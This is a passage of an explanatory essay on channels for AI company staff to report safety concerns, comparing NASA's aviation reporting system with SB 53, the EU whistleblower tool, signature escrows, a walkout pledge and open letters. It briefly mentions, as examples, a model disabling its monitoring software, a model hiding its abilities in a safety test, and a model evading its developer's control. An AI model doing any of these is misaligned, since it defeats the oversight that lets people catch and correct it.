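1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in an account, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. An analyst may phone the person to clarify details.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof that the person filed a report, and removes identifying details from its own records.
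4. Analysts add selected reports to a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

A report is therefore confidential at first and later becomes anonymous. NASA says it has collected more than 1.4 million reports without ever exposing a sender's identity.

Pilots also gain by reporting a violation within ten days, because the FAA will then not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This applies only if the violation was accidental, involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violations on record in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. A regulation quoted by NASA (2016) prevents the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence against anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

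People are more likely to report if they can see that someone reads the reports. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and had sent 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA can't order such changes, so it depends on airports and the FAA to act.

### Channels for AI company staff

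AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, but California and the European Union have created official reporting channels. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an online whistleblowing tool run by the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

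| | US aviation | California's SB 53 | EU tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities or the company itself | The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act |
| Who can report | People who work in aviation, and others with safety concerns | Employees of the developers, with wider rights for some safety staff | People with a professional connection to an AI provider |
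| What they can report | Hazards and mistakes | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Harmful practices and violations of the AI Act |
| Main protection | Removal of names and limited immunity | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large companies | Anonymity for those who want it |

A pilot usually reports their own mistake or a hazard that doesn't embarrass anyone in particular, and may avoid a fine by doing so. Someone who uses the AI channels is usually accusing their employer, and the law can at best leave them no worse off. The Attorney General and the AI Office, like the FAA, also enforce the law. An employee who wants a company punished may prefer reporting to an enforcer, but one who helped cause the problem may not.

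Any employee can report violations of SB 53. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These are the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though the institute considers the boundary of the group unclear. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified.

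Even covered employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, according to the act's text on FindLaw. This protection covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

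The act also requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who reported a problem every month and tell directors about reports every quarter, excluding any director the report accuses. NASA's experience with airlines suggests that staff may not be fully frank in such channels, and that companies may be tempted to bury embarrassing findings. Even a company that investigates properly may not warn its competitors, which is why the TWA crew didn't know what United's pilots knew.

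Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, argue that the protections are not good enough as written, but that California could improve them by how it interprets the law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report of anonymised information about employees' disclosures from January 2027. That could give the public its first official indication of how many people use the law.

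The European tool lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission launched the tool in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation was not due to begin until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Early users had to rely on the AI Office to keep their identities secret.

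A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report breaches of federal law or a failure to address a substantial and specific danger from AI. Unlike SB 53, it would protect people who report such dangers even if they have no particular safety duties.

### Why a belief about risk is hard to report

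Reporting channels work best for facts that someone else can check. An employee might report that a model disabled its monitoring software on 3 March and that a manager deleted the log. An investigator can look for the log, question the manager and decide whether the company broke a rule. If the same employee reports a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2040, the investigator can't check that estimate in the same way.

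SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the text on FindLaw, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Many researchers worry less about one company's next model than about competition that pushes every company to move too fast. They could be right even if no single developer poses a specific danger.

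Reporting channels would also collect alarming accounts and few reassuring ones, even if researchers trusted them completely, because a researcher who thinks colleagues are exaggerating the danger has no violation to report.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger for a similar reason. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The number rose because air traffic grew and far more people knew about the system and used it, not because flying became 22 times more dangerous. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. If the Attorney General's first summary mentions three disclosures, readers will not know whether AI companies have few problems or their staff are afraid to report them.

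A reporting channel can improve outsiders' judgments by giving them the evidence behind an insider's fear. Someone who learns that a model hid its abilities in a safety test can judge the risk themselves, without having to decide whether the employee who reported it was sincere.

### Speaking only if others do

Some employees might speak publicly if they knew that enough colleagues would join them. An *information escrow* keeps a statement secret and releases it only under a set condition, such as enough others saying the same. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed escrows in 2012 for subjects such as sexual harassment, where the first person to complain takes the greatest risk.

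Take a team of ten people who are considering a public warning about their company's safety practices:

| Staff | Condition for signing |
|---|---|
| One researcher | None |
| Three engineers | At least three others sign |
| Three safety specialists | At least five others sign |
| Two managers | At least eight others sign |
| One sceptic | Will not sign |

If they have to sign one after another in public, the researcher signs and nobody follows, because the engineers won't sign until they see three names. An outsider would conclude that one person in ten is worried.

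With an escrow, everyone except the sceptic privately submits a signature and a condition. The holder looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is satisfied. Nine people have signed, so each has eight others, which is enough even for the managers, and the holder publishes all nine names. If one manager had stayed out, each signatory would have had only seven others, which is too few for the second manager. The holder would have kept the second manager's name secret and published the other seven.

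A simpler escrow uses one threshold for everybody, and a higher threshold can produce more signatures than a lower one. If the organisers promise to publish once five people have signed, each person can count on only four others. That is enough for only the researcher and the engineers, so four people sign and nothing is published. If the threshold is six, the safety specialists also sign and seven names are published. If it is nine, the managers join too. A threshold of ten would fail because the sceptic would not sign.

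Escrows can also expose people. A hacker or a court might obtain the list before the condition is met, or an employer could have loyal staff submit false signatures. If only the researcher and one engineer had signed, two false signatures would give the engineer the three others they were waiting for, and the holder would publish the engineer's name with only one real ally.

The number of people who sign a statement through an escrow depends on their courage and tactics as well as their beliefs about risk. Someone may fear extinction and still consider a public letter useless. The statement could include a probability, such as "I put the chance of extinction by 2050 above 10%", which would at least make clear what the signatories believe. Staff of a safety organisation who think their colleagues exaggerate the risk could also use an escrow to say so together.

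### The walkout pledge

The May 2026 LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes an escrow for actions instead of statements. Employees would promise to stop advancing AI's capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* people at each leading company signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out or do only safety work. The post leaves *K* and *N* open and suggests surveying employees to find out what they might accept.

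Employees would sign with their real names, but the organisers would keep the names secret until the condition was met. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, using labels such as "Org. A" instead of company names. The proposal initially lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Requiring *N* people at every company gives each workforce a veto. If *N* were 50 and DeepSeek had 49 signatures, all the names would stay secret even if thousands had signed elsewhere.

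The author argues that a promise to do something costly is more informative than an opinion. That is true only if people expect to have to keep the promise. If an employee thinks the condition has a 1% chance of being met and a walkout would cost them $100,000, the expected cost of pledging is only $1,000. People might therefore sign most readily while the pledge seems very unlikely to take effect, and withdraw as the number of signatures approaches *N*. The author suggests letting people revoke a pledge when their circumstances change.

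A low count would be just as hard to interpret. The author suggests that failure would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act. But it would not show that they are unworried, since they might think that a pause would do harm, or they might fear dismissal, which would leave foreign staff on some American work visas with 60 days to find another employer.

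The post was a request for comments, and its author said they could not lead the project. It doesn't solve the problem of confirming where people work without alerting their employers. Cryptographic proofs based on work e-mail could help, though the author doubts that any method is free of risk.

### Two open letters

Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only one still worked at one of these companies (Google DeepMind).

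One would expect that pattern if current staff feared retaliation, particularly as OpenAI had only just dropped its restrictive exit papers. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while much of the risk from AI was not yet regulated.

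Readers had to trust the organisers that the six unnamed people existed and worked at the companies listed in the letter. The seven people who signed publicly made this easier, since they were risking their own reputations. But thirteen people are a tiny share of the companies' staff, and readers couldn't tell from the letter how many others had seen it and declined to sign.

Two years later, many more people were willing to give their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported a higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

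The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI research done by AI. It does not call for any company to slow down now, and it gives no probability of disaster.

People with very different views could sign the statement. In a comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories,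 told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories, about 6%, had added a personal comment. For everyone else, readers know only that they accepted the text. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both honestly sign it, so readers can learn almost nothing about the average estimate from the number of signatures.

Signing was also fairly safe. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company. The statement calls for rules that would apply to everyone, so it does not disadvantage any employer. At a company whose leaders had signed, some staff may even have worried more about not signing than about signing. Sceptics can also find the familiar commercial motive in the statement, since it says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

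Even so, the letter is good evidence against the idea that AI company staff are afraid to mention the danger at all, since more than a thousand of them publicly endorsed its warning about losing control of AI. If they hide anything, it is more likely to be how probable they think a disaster is, or what they would give up to prevent one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Worried employees can now point to the colleagues who signed instead of guessing what they think.

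The organisers could have learned more by offering several statements of increasing strength. The mildest might have called for research into ways of slowing AI, and the strongest for an immediate pause. If 1,000 people had signed the mildest and 50 the strongest, readers would have had some idea of how opinion was divided. But employees would still have signed publicly, and some would probably have signed nothing stronger than their manager had.

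### Anonymous sources in the press

Journalists can publish the views of unnamed insiders, but readers usually can't tell how many people hold those views. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that a consensus had developed "among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions.

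Axios doesn't report how many employees hold the view or how many people it asked. A consensus among some employees could mean five friends who agree with each other or half the company. People familiar with internal discussions could also be former staff, investors or people at other companies, and some of those would have an interest in making Anthropic look extreme. Axios may have checked this carefully, but readers can't repeat the check. Field and colleagues also withheld their sources' names, but they published their questions, the number of people they invited and each participant's type of employer.

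The day before, Axios had reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some models could ever be released safely. That report is more informative, because two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same story. But it still doesn't show what share of the staff were worried.

Amodei responded to the report on employees' views by calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei's denial and the claim about employees could both be true, since a chief executive can disagree with some of his staff. He also had reasons to sound moderate. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had gone public the week before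 and that its shares fell below their initial price that day.

The two sides may have been talking about different things. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. An employee who told a colleague that people should hand more decisions to AI might have meant either. Readers can look up Amodei's past remarks and decide for themselves, because he made them under his own name, but they have no transcript of what the employees said and no way to ask what they meant.

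Coxon's claim that executives voice fear in private has the same weakness, although he made it under his own name. Anthropic could settle the dispute about its staff by having an outside surveyor poll all of them anonymously on which decisions they would hand to AI and under what conditions. Even if half refused to answer, the public would know how many had been asked.
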